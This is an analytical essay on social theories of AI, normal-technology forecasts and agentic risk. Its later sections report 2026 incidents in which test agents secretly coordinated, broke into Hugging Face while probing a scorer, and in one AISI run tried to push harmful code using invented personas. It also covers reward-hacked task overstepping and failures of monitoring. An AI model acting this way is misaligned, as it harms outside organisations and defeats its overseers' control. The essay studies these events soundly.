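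The realist explains the shared fault better. The sociomaterialist is right that keeping an artefact the same takes work, but a realist can agree. Painters keep a steel bridge from rusting, but they aren't the reason steel holds more than timber. The harm still depends on who is using the model and isn't a property of the weights, since a model that agrees with a mistaken surgeon might kill somebody when the same agreement with a mistaken novelist may do no damage.

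### Where the tendency came from

Andrew Dryhurst's paper on AI in the *Journal of Critical Realism*, which Carrigan quotes at length in *Against an instrumentalist understanding of AI*, bears on where such tendencies come from. Dryhurst objects that much social science treats AI as a tool and considers only what it does. He accepts that this is necessary up to a point, because there are so many uses and models, and companies are often secretive about them. But he thinks it limits researchers to the present, since it leaves out how people came to build these systems as they did.

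He describes AI systems as "open complex systems embedded in other open complex systems". In critical realism, a system is open if outside causes can interfere with it. A laboratory test tries to close the system by keeping such causes out. The same model may therefore detect 90% of cases in the test and fewer on the ward, even though it has lost none of its powers, just as a magnet still attracts a nail that somebody is holding back.

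Dryhurst wants to trace how companies' interests, regulation, supply chains and the economics of the Internet shaped the models. The agreeable model might have such a history, in which a company that depends on subscriptions asks users to rate answers, users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and the company trains the next model on those ratings. In Archer's terms, a business model existed first, people acted within it, and the weights they produced became a condition under which the hospital, the school and the law firm act.

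Evidence for each of those steps would fill the gap in the realist's account. Dryhurst's wording is much more general. He calls AI systems "intertwined" with regulations, supply chains and more, which sounds much like Orlikowski, and listing intertwined things does not show which of them mattered. Mutch's complaint would apply to realists too if they offered only such a list. Carrigan, who admires the paper, remarks that its point can be made without the vocabulary of critical realism.

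### Whether researchers would find anything different

If the vocabulary is optional, the dispute may affect only how researchers write up what they find. Both sides can interview the same nurses and read the same logs. *Critical Realism in Information Systems Research* (Mingers, Mutch and Willcocks, 2013) recommends mixing methods, arguing that different kinds of object need different methods, but researchers on either side can do that. Carrigan concedes that sociomaterial researchers can work out the order of events, but he thinks they do so in spite of their concepts, which don't prompt them to.

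Keeping people and artefacts distinct can change a study's result. Suppose that nurses' recorded response times to alerts get worse from 10 March, after the vendor updated the software on 3 March but before the hospital cut the night shift on 1 April. A realist who is looking for a sequence will see that the cut can't have started the decline. A researcher who describes how alerts, rotas and screens together produce "slow response" may mention both events without ruling either out.

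The sociomaterial researcher might do better at spotting a measurement error. She is used to asking how measurements are made, so she may check when the software starts timing the nurses. She could discover that the updated version starts when the model produces a score, whereas the old version waited until the alert reached the screen. The nurses would then be no slower than before, and the realist would have been explaining a decline that never happened. To explain this to the hospital, though, she has to distinguish the change in the software's timing from the nurses' unchanged speed.

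## AI as a social technology and as a normal technology

One can treat people and artefacts as distinct, as the realists do, and still expect institutions to determine most of what AI does. Two widely read accounts take this position. Neither relies on the strong claim, since both describe what models are like before discussing how people use them.

### Grain, growth targets and language models

In a 2025 paper in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that large models are cultural technologies, like libraries and languages, and also social ones, like markets and bureaucracies. They considered it a mistake to think of the models as agents in the making. Farrell and Shalizi developed the social part of the argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre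 at Columbia University. They define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people.

They think a language model and a tax office both do *coarse-graining*, which means summarizing something complicated by keeping some features and dropping the rest. They build on Herbert Simon, who worked on both AI and public administration. Simon thought that people can take in only a little information at a time, so they need institutions that simplify the world for them. For instance, a baker can learn from the price of flour that it has become scarce without learning why.

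Summaries like these also create winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top grade allows 2% dirt. A grain elevator, which is a warehouse that buys and stores grain, pays one farmer the top price for wheat with 1% dirt and pays another farmer less for the same amount with 3%. The elevator's owner then mixes the two loads, which brings the dirt to 2%, and sells everything at the top price. Farmers at the time felt that somebody was robbing them but found it hard to explain how.

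Farrell and Shalizi's examples from bureaucracy include China's growth figures. Senior officials have judged provincial administrators partly by whether their province's GDP rose. That number leaves out nearly everything about a province of tens of millions of people, and local officials learned to inflate it. Their superiors then looked for figures that were harder to fake. Earlier, under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

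A language model is a coarse-graining of its training text. Its weights are far too small to store all of that text, so they mostly capture its common patterns. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi cite, sees this as a problem for governments that use AI to analyse public comments. If a city receives 8,000 comments on a planned road, a model will probably report correctly that most people worry about noise and parking. But if only one comment, from a retired engineer, mentions that a drain under the route floods, the summary may well omit it.

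Farrell and Shalizi say that every statistical model gives up some performance in rare situations to do better in common ones. This is plausible for a model of a given size, because its capacity is limited. But a new model could still handle rare cases at least as well as an older one, or as a tired city clerk with 8,000 comments to read on a deadline. The city could test this by planting twenty unusual but useful comments and counting how many the model and the clerk each pick out.

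### Readers and authors

Their most surprising claim is that a language model creates a social relation between its users and the people who wrote its training text. Someone who asks a chatbot how to prune an apple tree gets advice that depends on what gardeners once wrote, though she seems to be dealing only with a machine. Such relations are common in modern life. A person who buys a shirt is connected to whoever sewed it, even if he sees only a label and a price.

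Farrell and Shalizi note that anyone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to particular sources. They cite a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues that used a statistical method to estimate which training texts most influenced a given output, so researchers can partly check the claim.

But the relation between the user and the gardener is weaker than the one between a shirt's buyer and the person who sewed it. Some of the shirt's price reaches the person who made it, whereas the gardener usually gets nothing and never learns that anyone used her advice. She can't correct it either. There is also a company between her and the user, which chooses the texts and trains the model to answer in a certain way. Still, this account makes it hard to avoid asking whether the gardener deserves payment, a question unlikely to occur to anyone who sees only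 a user and a machine.

### Officials with language models

Farrell and Shalizi argue against people who expect AI to replace bureaucracy. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier suggested in 2025 that a single vast AI system might one day do all the work of a government department, quickly and without emotion. They also warned that a state run this way could become inscrutable and threaten people's freedom. In accounts like this, the main problem with bureaucracy is that orders get distorted as they pass down the hierarchy.

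The reply is that much of an official's work is choosing between goals that have no common scale. America's War Production Board, for example, had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A computer can find the cheapest way to make a thousand trucks, but first somebody has to decide how many refrigerators a truck is worth. This is a good argument that AI will not take the politics out of government, but a weaker one that AI would choose badly, because the officials had no common scale either.

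Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to keep competing in new ways. If Beijing rates its provincial officials using model-written reports, those officials will have their staff produce documents that make the reports flattering. A model could also translate between the jargons of the American army and navy, which currently cause confusion. But the two services sometimes use different words because they do things differently, and a smooth translation could hide those differences until they have to work together. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with language models will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts suppose.

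### What "normal" means

Farrell and Shalizi avoid firm predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of models, are more willing to make them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that the Knight Institute also published, they reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean minor. They use it partly to describe AI today, partly to forecast the foreseeable future, and partly to advise treating AI as a tool that people can and should control.

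"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four things that people often confuse. *Methods* are techniques such as language models, and *applications* are the products that companies build with them. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require new laws, job descriptions and habits. For example, a laboratory might take only months to find a better way to predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. The vendor then has to build it into an alert, and the hospital has to buy the alert and train its nurses. The health service may also have to settle who is liable if the alert misses a patient, and faster research does little to speed that up.

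Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to set the pace of AI adoption, partly because of safety. They describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from the doctor's response to it. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators reason to move slowly.

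Another reason is the need to reorganise work. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electrification alone did not save them much. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, hired and trained people differently, and gave workers more freedom. Trist's colleagues would have recognised this as a case for joint optimisation, since the new machinery paid off only with a new way of organising work.

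Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They said that a long causal chain links more capable models to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. They concluded that people have many chances to shape the outcome and should worry less about how fast models improve. They added that many readers find this almost tautological, and that anyone who accepts it already holds their view.

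Few would dispute that a model has to be used before it has most of its effects, but we can't infer from this whether the steps from a model to those effects take three years or thirty. The original essay forecast that diffusion would take decades, and that forecast needs separate evidence, either from the spread of electricity or from the spread of AI.

Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, also complained that Narayanan and Kapoor make few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they can't foresee these consequences. In the guide, they point out that chatbots' tendency to flatter users, and the delusions that some people developed in long conversations with them, surprised most observers, while the widespread AI election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. They recommend resilience, meaning that institutions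 should prepare to recover from many kinds of shock instead of trying to predict each one.

### Whether the past is a guide

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superhuman levels within a few years. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing for the group, says the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The group expects this to begin within two to ten years and to lead to models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

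Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Even a very capable model has to wait for the results of a drug trial. This is convincing for drug trials, but less so for work done entirely on computers. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, also raises the possibility that a superhuman programmer would have general skills that carried over to fields where feedback is scarce, and so would need fewer trials.

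In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure needs caution. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 view is harder to defend now.

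They also disagree about how far AI can surpass human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they thought people were already near the limit in these tasks. In the comments under Alexander's essay, someone replying for the AI Futures Project objected that the best performers ought to bunch together if they were close to a limit, and that in mathematics the best person in a group keeps getting better as the group grows, all the way up to Einstein. A reader answered that the great minds of ancient Greece seem roughly comparable to Einstein, despite enormous population growth since then. But the same reader thought the limit came from human brains and would not hold back AI.

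Narayanan and Kapoor say that this misses their point, because the human ability they mean includes the use of tools, and AI is a tool. People with better computers, for example, forecast better. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from 2026, replies that this makes their claim true by definition. If we count every improvement in AI as an improvement in the people who use it, AI can never overtake them. In chess, teams of a person and a computer were said for some years to beat the best computers, until about 2013, when the person stopped adding anything. The objection seems right. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking whether a person with AI does better than the same AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that in chess the person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

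A June 2026 study challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted an earlier donation test because people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, the new result does not refute their prediction, since the donors may not have acted against their own interests. But the study did compare AI with trained people, and AI was clearly more persuasive.

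*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right to expect it, would not make AI normal. Slow adoption shows that institutions are slow, and a change that takes fifty years can still be unlike any before it. The essay also argues that earlier technologies helped people think, while AI imitates thinking and can replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor propose only that we treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and don't claim to have sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. That leaves open whether those technologies are a good guide to AI, given that electricity, for example, was never a possible replacement for lawyers.

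### Adoption and revenue in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They pointed out in the guide that almost a year after OpenAI added slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. An earlier survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

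Those figures are old, and spending has since risen very fast. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it was above $40 billion, according to The Business Times. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July. Revenue is better evidence of use than a count of user accounts, because many businesses pay according to how much they use. These customers no longer fit the description of people who have access to AI but barely use it.

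Figures on business returns from AI look different. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found something similar in programming, where AI use is more advanced than in most work. According to MIT Sloan's summary in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

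This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A sixfold gap between writing code and releasing it suggests that something other than typing was holding programmers back, such as testing or deciding what to build. The flat downloads suggest that users' attention was also a limit. But the same numbers would appear if the benefits lagged by a year or two, as they might while firms learned what to do with the extra code.

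Smaller firms have moved more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both reported in August 2026 on a Census Bureau question about whether American firms use AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about 6 percentage points a year. At that rate it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%. New technologies often spread faster in the middle of their adoption, so it could take much less time. But a firm that uses AI to draft emails counts as a user, and reorganising the firm around AI would take longer.

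So the forecast that AI will take decades to spread looks too slow for adoption by large companies, but it could still be right for the economy as a whole. If the share of firms reporting higher profits stays flat for several more years while spending keeps doubling, AI will look a lot like electricity in Edison's time, but that comparison will have been misleading if the share jumps within a year or two.

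### Large harms without a sudden takeover

AI could do enormous harm even if it changes society slowly, through institutions that people run. That harm would not require catastrophic misalignment, in which powerful AI pursues goals that conflict with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost livelihoods, each of which weakens a society's ability to cope with the others. Eventually the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived. For example, a country might recover from a week-long power cut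 if people trust the government's instructions and have savings, but not if years of forged messages have destroyed their trust and many have lost their jobs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a related process in which people lose influence over the institutions they live under. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition will push institutions to replace people and depend on them less, even if nobody plans it and no AI system rebels.

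Taxes show how this could work. In a hypothetical country with a national income of 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it raises 18 from wages and 6 from capital. Three quarters of its revenue therefore depends on people having jobs.

Firms then begin to replace staff with AI, because any firm that doesn't has higher costs than its rivals. National income doubles to 200, but wages fall to 40 and income from capital rises to 160. The government now raises 12 from wages and 24 from capital. Its total revenue looks very good, having grown from 24 to 36, but only a third of it comes from workers. GDP looks even better, but it is a coarse-graining that doesn't record who earned what.

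A general strike, which would once have threatened most of the government's income, now threatens much less of it. The companies that own the AI systems supply much of the rest, and ministers listen to them more closely. If these companies ask for a law that makes it easier to replace staff in schools and hospitals, it passes because the unions that would have fought it have fewer members. Wages fall further, and the next such law meets even less resistance. If the government also uses AI in its police force and tax offices, it no longer needs to worry that officials will refuse an unpopular order.

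There is limited evidence for the first step. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and they measured nothing close to the invented country's collapse in wages.

It is doubtful that a government's source of income determines its behaviour. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a responsive democracy, whereas several other oil states have not. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that a country's starting point matters and that dependence on taxpayers is only one of the things that keep a government responsive. People who lose their jobs also keep their votes. They could vote to tax capital at 30% as well, or to give every citizen a share in the companies,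 as long as they do so while their votes still influence the government.

Kulveit and colleagues take seriously a future in which AI can do almost everything people do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They think market forces will encourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. If they are right, the chain of events that Kulveit and colleagues describe would stop near its beginning, since firms would still need to employ and pay people. But competition favours human oversight only while overseers catch enough mistakes to be worth their wages. A firm could cut its costs by dismissing an overseer who added as little as a grandmaster now adds to a chess computer.

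## AI systems as agents: the opposing case and the incidents of 2026

The accounts so far mostly assume that people decide what an AI system should do, even if they misjudge its effects. Many AI researchers think this assumption is becoming unsafe. In their view, the most advanced systems are turning into agents that pursue goals over many steps, including goals that nobody gave them.

### Where such a goal could come from

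In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues made this case in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). A chess program is highly intelligent and goal-directed within its game but has very limited affordances. They warn that companies are trying to build systems with a great deal of all three, and that people could permanently lose control of them.

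They trace the danger to training. In reinforcement learning, a company lets a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This also strengthens any shortcut that the scoring fails to catch. Suppose a company trains an agent to help nurses respond to alerts faster. In some attempts, the agent holds an alert back until a nurse is already at the screen. The recorded response times fall, the score goes up, and the weights shift towards holding alerts back. A second hospital that installs the model will probably get the same behaviour, even though no manager wanted it.

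Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, often says that a system that can set its own subgoals will tend to seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal.

The argument needs only a thin idea of agency, which we can test by blocking a system's way. An agent tries another route, whereas Latour's door-closer, if jammed, leaves the door open. Passing this test doesn't require consciousness. People who investigate these systems often write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, but these words need only mean that the belief or goal appears in the agent's written reasoning and fits what it did.

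### A break-in that nobody ordered

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model with tools, a task and limited computing power. Most of the agents that caused the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

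The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They learned that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to leave each other messages. Over five days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of the agents reached the internet, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents a week later.

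Early reports, such as one from Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the tasks could not be done in the way the instructions required. The agents had worked out the answers another way, but a paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

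METR's investigators also looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 more broadly in gaining infrastructure or login credentials. The last figure is the closest the incident comes to Hinton's argument, but it is rough because AI did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.

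### The case for calling them agents

No person asked for the attack, and the instructions ruled it out by allowing only one route to each answer. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many statements like this, but they very rarely led an agent to stop. One agent declined to join because the activity was malicious. Another carried on but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

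The agents also organised themselves. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of theirs on to others. The agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing work, and began signing important messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agreed to experiments that would ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

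The strongest evidence that the tendency belonged to the model is that, just before this, new agents started message boards with no old messages to copy. Agents in training had used improvised boards since May. On 6 July, after an earlier compromise, OpenAI replaced the shared service that carried the messages, which erased them all. By 8 July new agents had started two more boards on the replacement service, using different methods, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

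OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's, describing how training could have produced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as common overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI also found individual cases in which training had rewarded the wrong thing. In one, an agent was told to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent went outside the limits of its task to change the time, and earned a reward. This is very close to the mechanism Bengio and colleagues had warned about.

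Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR acknowledges that relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, weakens her team's evidence. The records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators had Sol analyse most of them. Its analyses often favoured the agents, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled them. The investigators also could not run the research model themselves.

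### The case for blaming the test

The same reports support a different account, in which a badly run test produced the attack. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents but gave them all access to one service for installing software, which did not keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests about hacking, to measure the most its models could do.

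It had also set tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. This set made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. To compare the two kinds of task, divide each share of the discussion by the number of tasks behind it:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may just be very hard, but the difference is still strong evidence that the agents' circumstances mattered. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

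Supervision failed repeatedly. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed what it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the people in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. As with the shifts on the longwall that Trist and Bamforth studied, each group knew about its own part of the problem, and nobody had the job of putting the parts together.

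After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into systems outside its task under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and surrounding software that the company uses in its products could cut the rate of break-ins by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, but such a large drop from changing the set-up is difficult to explain if the outcome depends on the model alone.

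According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, some commentators wondered whether incidents like these were publicity stunts to show off powerful products. Suchman's warning that talk of AI as a single powerful thing helps its promoters gives some reason for this suspicion. But one company published a list of the alerts it had failed to act on, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to look impressive.

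### What the two readings have in common

According to CyberScoop's story on the report, OpenAI concluded that alignment, or keeping a model's goals in line with people's, had failed as much as security had. That seems right up to a point. The agents would not have reached Hugging Face if the barriers had held, and agents that gave up on impossible tasks would probably never have tested the barriers. But the two causes depend on each other, so there is no single correct way to decide how much of the result each one caused, as with the clinics' weaker model and poor habits.

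If the test was to blame, better isolation and solvable tasks should largely end the trouble. But if the model was to blame, the same tendency should appear in other organisations' tests, which have different weak points.

Both readings can also overlook how much the agents affected one another. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the message board. Yet METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Selection explains some of this, since agents that had already broken one rule were more likely to break another. But agents also recruited each other, sometimes with a lot of pressure. Callon would have called this enrolment, and his symmetrical vocabulary fits these agents rather better than the scallops he studied.

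The middle claim therefore still holds, though in an unexpected form. Much of what the 700 agents could do was a property of the group, so testing them one at a time would have missed it. But the group consisted of agents and software, and no people took part in its discussions. A sociotechnical study that began with users and managers could have explained why OpenAI did not stop the attack, but it would have missed how the agents came to plan it.

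### Changing the model and keeping the test

We can't tell from the Hugging Face attack how much the choice of model mattered. About 95% of the attackers ran on the research model and 5% on Sol, but we can't turn those shares into rates because we don't know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If it had launched 19 research agents for every Sol agent, agents of both kinds would have been equally likely to take part. Size is unlikely to explain any difference, since OpenAI described the research model in a summary as comparable in scale to Sol.

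*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally provides a better comparison. It describes a test in late July in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, but in some runs they used it to target real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

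AISI counted 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported how many runs each model had, and that both of Sol's actions came from the same run. We can get the remaining figures by subtraction.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 | 1 | 0 |
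| Share of runs | 21% | 3% | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this and every run were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference between the models.

But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In the extreme case, one Mythos 5 run would have started everything and the other eight would have followed it, leaving each model with one original case, in 43 runs and 35 respectively. In its summary, AISI attributes the cases mainly to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The difference between the models may well be real, but ten runs that could influence one another can't establish its size.

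The test had other faults too. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This resembles OpenAI's impossible tasks and might have affected some models more than others. But the mistake doesn't explain every case, because in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the information it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also had not told the agents to keep away from real people. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoting AISI's findings in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calls this kind of overstepping "genie behavior". The name fits both readings, because a person makes the wish and the genie decides how to grant it.

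### What a difference between models can show

P(*U* | *w*, *x*) is the chance of an unsanctioned action, where *w* is again the model's weights and *x* is the set-up, including the task, tools and safeguards. AISI's July test varied *w* and kept *x* roughly fixed. If the testing organisation entirely explained unsanctioned actions, rates should be similar for every model. The July shares of 21% and 3% count against that explanation, though not strongly, because the runs could influence one another. OpenAI's follow-up experiments instead changed the instructions and software around a model, and the rate could fall to less than a hundredth.

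The factor of 100 between set-ups and the factor of about 7 between Mythos 5 and Sol both depend on which set-ups and models somebody chose to compare, so they don't show that the set-up matters more than the model. A language model from 2020, for example, would take no unsanctioned actions of this kind in any set-up, because it isn't capable of them.

Differences in capability can also distort a comparison of how inclined models are to attack if a test counts only completed attacks. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but one succeeds in three quarters of its attempts and the other in one quarter. The measured rates would be 30% and 10%, although the models were equally inclined to try. Whether a higher rate comes from skill or willingness matters little to a potential victim, but it matters to engineers because training a model to stay within its task might reduce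 its attempts without reducing its skill. The July figures are less affected by this problem because they include failed actions.

Testing models without their safeguards limits what we can infer about ordinary use. Suppose, with invented figures, that model J oversteps in 30% of runs without safeguards and model K in 6%. J follows instructions closely, so a standing instruction to stay within the task cuts its rate to 0.1%. K often ignores such instructions, so its rate falls only to 1%. A hospital that chose K based on the test without safeguards would have bought the riskier product. We can't determine from AISI's July test whether Mythos 5 and Sol differ in this way, because AISI ran it with the developers' hacking filters off.

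That doesn't mean the tests were unrealistic. AISI and OpenAI switched off the filters to find out what the models could do, and developers have good reason to keep running such tests. The set-up that mattered for Hugging Face was one without the usual safeguards. Even if safeguards make overstepping much rarer, many cases can remain. If a model oversteps in 20% of runs without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction leaves 0.2%, or 2,000 runs in every million.

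Limited evidence suggests that a model's tendency to overstep persists across organisations. Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack and also overstepped in one of AISI's 35 runs. The agent reading would predict this similarity, since the organisations and their tests were different. But both gave agents hard hacking tasks with the filters off, so the settings were fairly similar. A better test would give the same model a task like hospital scheduling, where it could also gain by breaking rules.

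Better evidence about where the tendencies come from would require experiments on training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behavior. For deeper inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see what changes. If a model trained without the rewarded shortcuts stopped breaking out of its tests, that would support Bengio's explanation. If it continued, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the general persistence that makes these models useful.

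### Organisation scholars and the word "agent"

Organisation scholars were already discussing machines as agents in 2021. That year Alex Murray, Jen Rhymer and David Sirmon proposed the term *conjoined agency* for a capacity to act with intention that people and technologies share. They asked whether a person or a machine develops the procedure for a task, and which of them selects the action. Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping argued in the same year that some information systems were no longer passive tools, and that researchers should study how people and systems delegate work to each other. Both proposals treat agency as something that can move between people and machines, a view that sociomaterial scholars would find too simple.

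The July attack fits neither account well. In Murray and colleagues' terms, agents both made the procedures and chose the actions, but no manager had decided that they should. Delegation does describe how one agent gave work to another, but the exercises OpenAI had delegated did not include breaking into another company.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, which the computer scientist Canhui Liu dated a week before the agents set up their main message board, offers a middle position. Liu calls groups of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". They divide up work, coordinate and follow routines, as human organisations do. But they are held together by their *context architecture* rather than by motivation, trust and loyalty. This architecture consists of the prompts, memory, tools, checks and permissions that determine what each agent receives and can do. Liu wants to treat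 such groups neither as neutral tools nor as human teams. He leaves open whether they are organisations, and studies how they behave.

Designers like to organise agents into committees and departments, but in Liu's simulations and trials these imitations of human organisation often did worse than arrangements in which agents shared a common record. Each handover can lose information, and the members of a committee may all make the same mistake. Three reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch about 94% (1 − 0.4³) if they are independent, but only 60% if they are copies of one model that all miss the same errors. Hundreds of the July agents, for example, worked for days to get around a check that did not exist, and their discussion did not correct the mistake.

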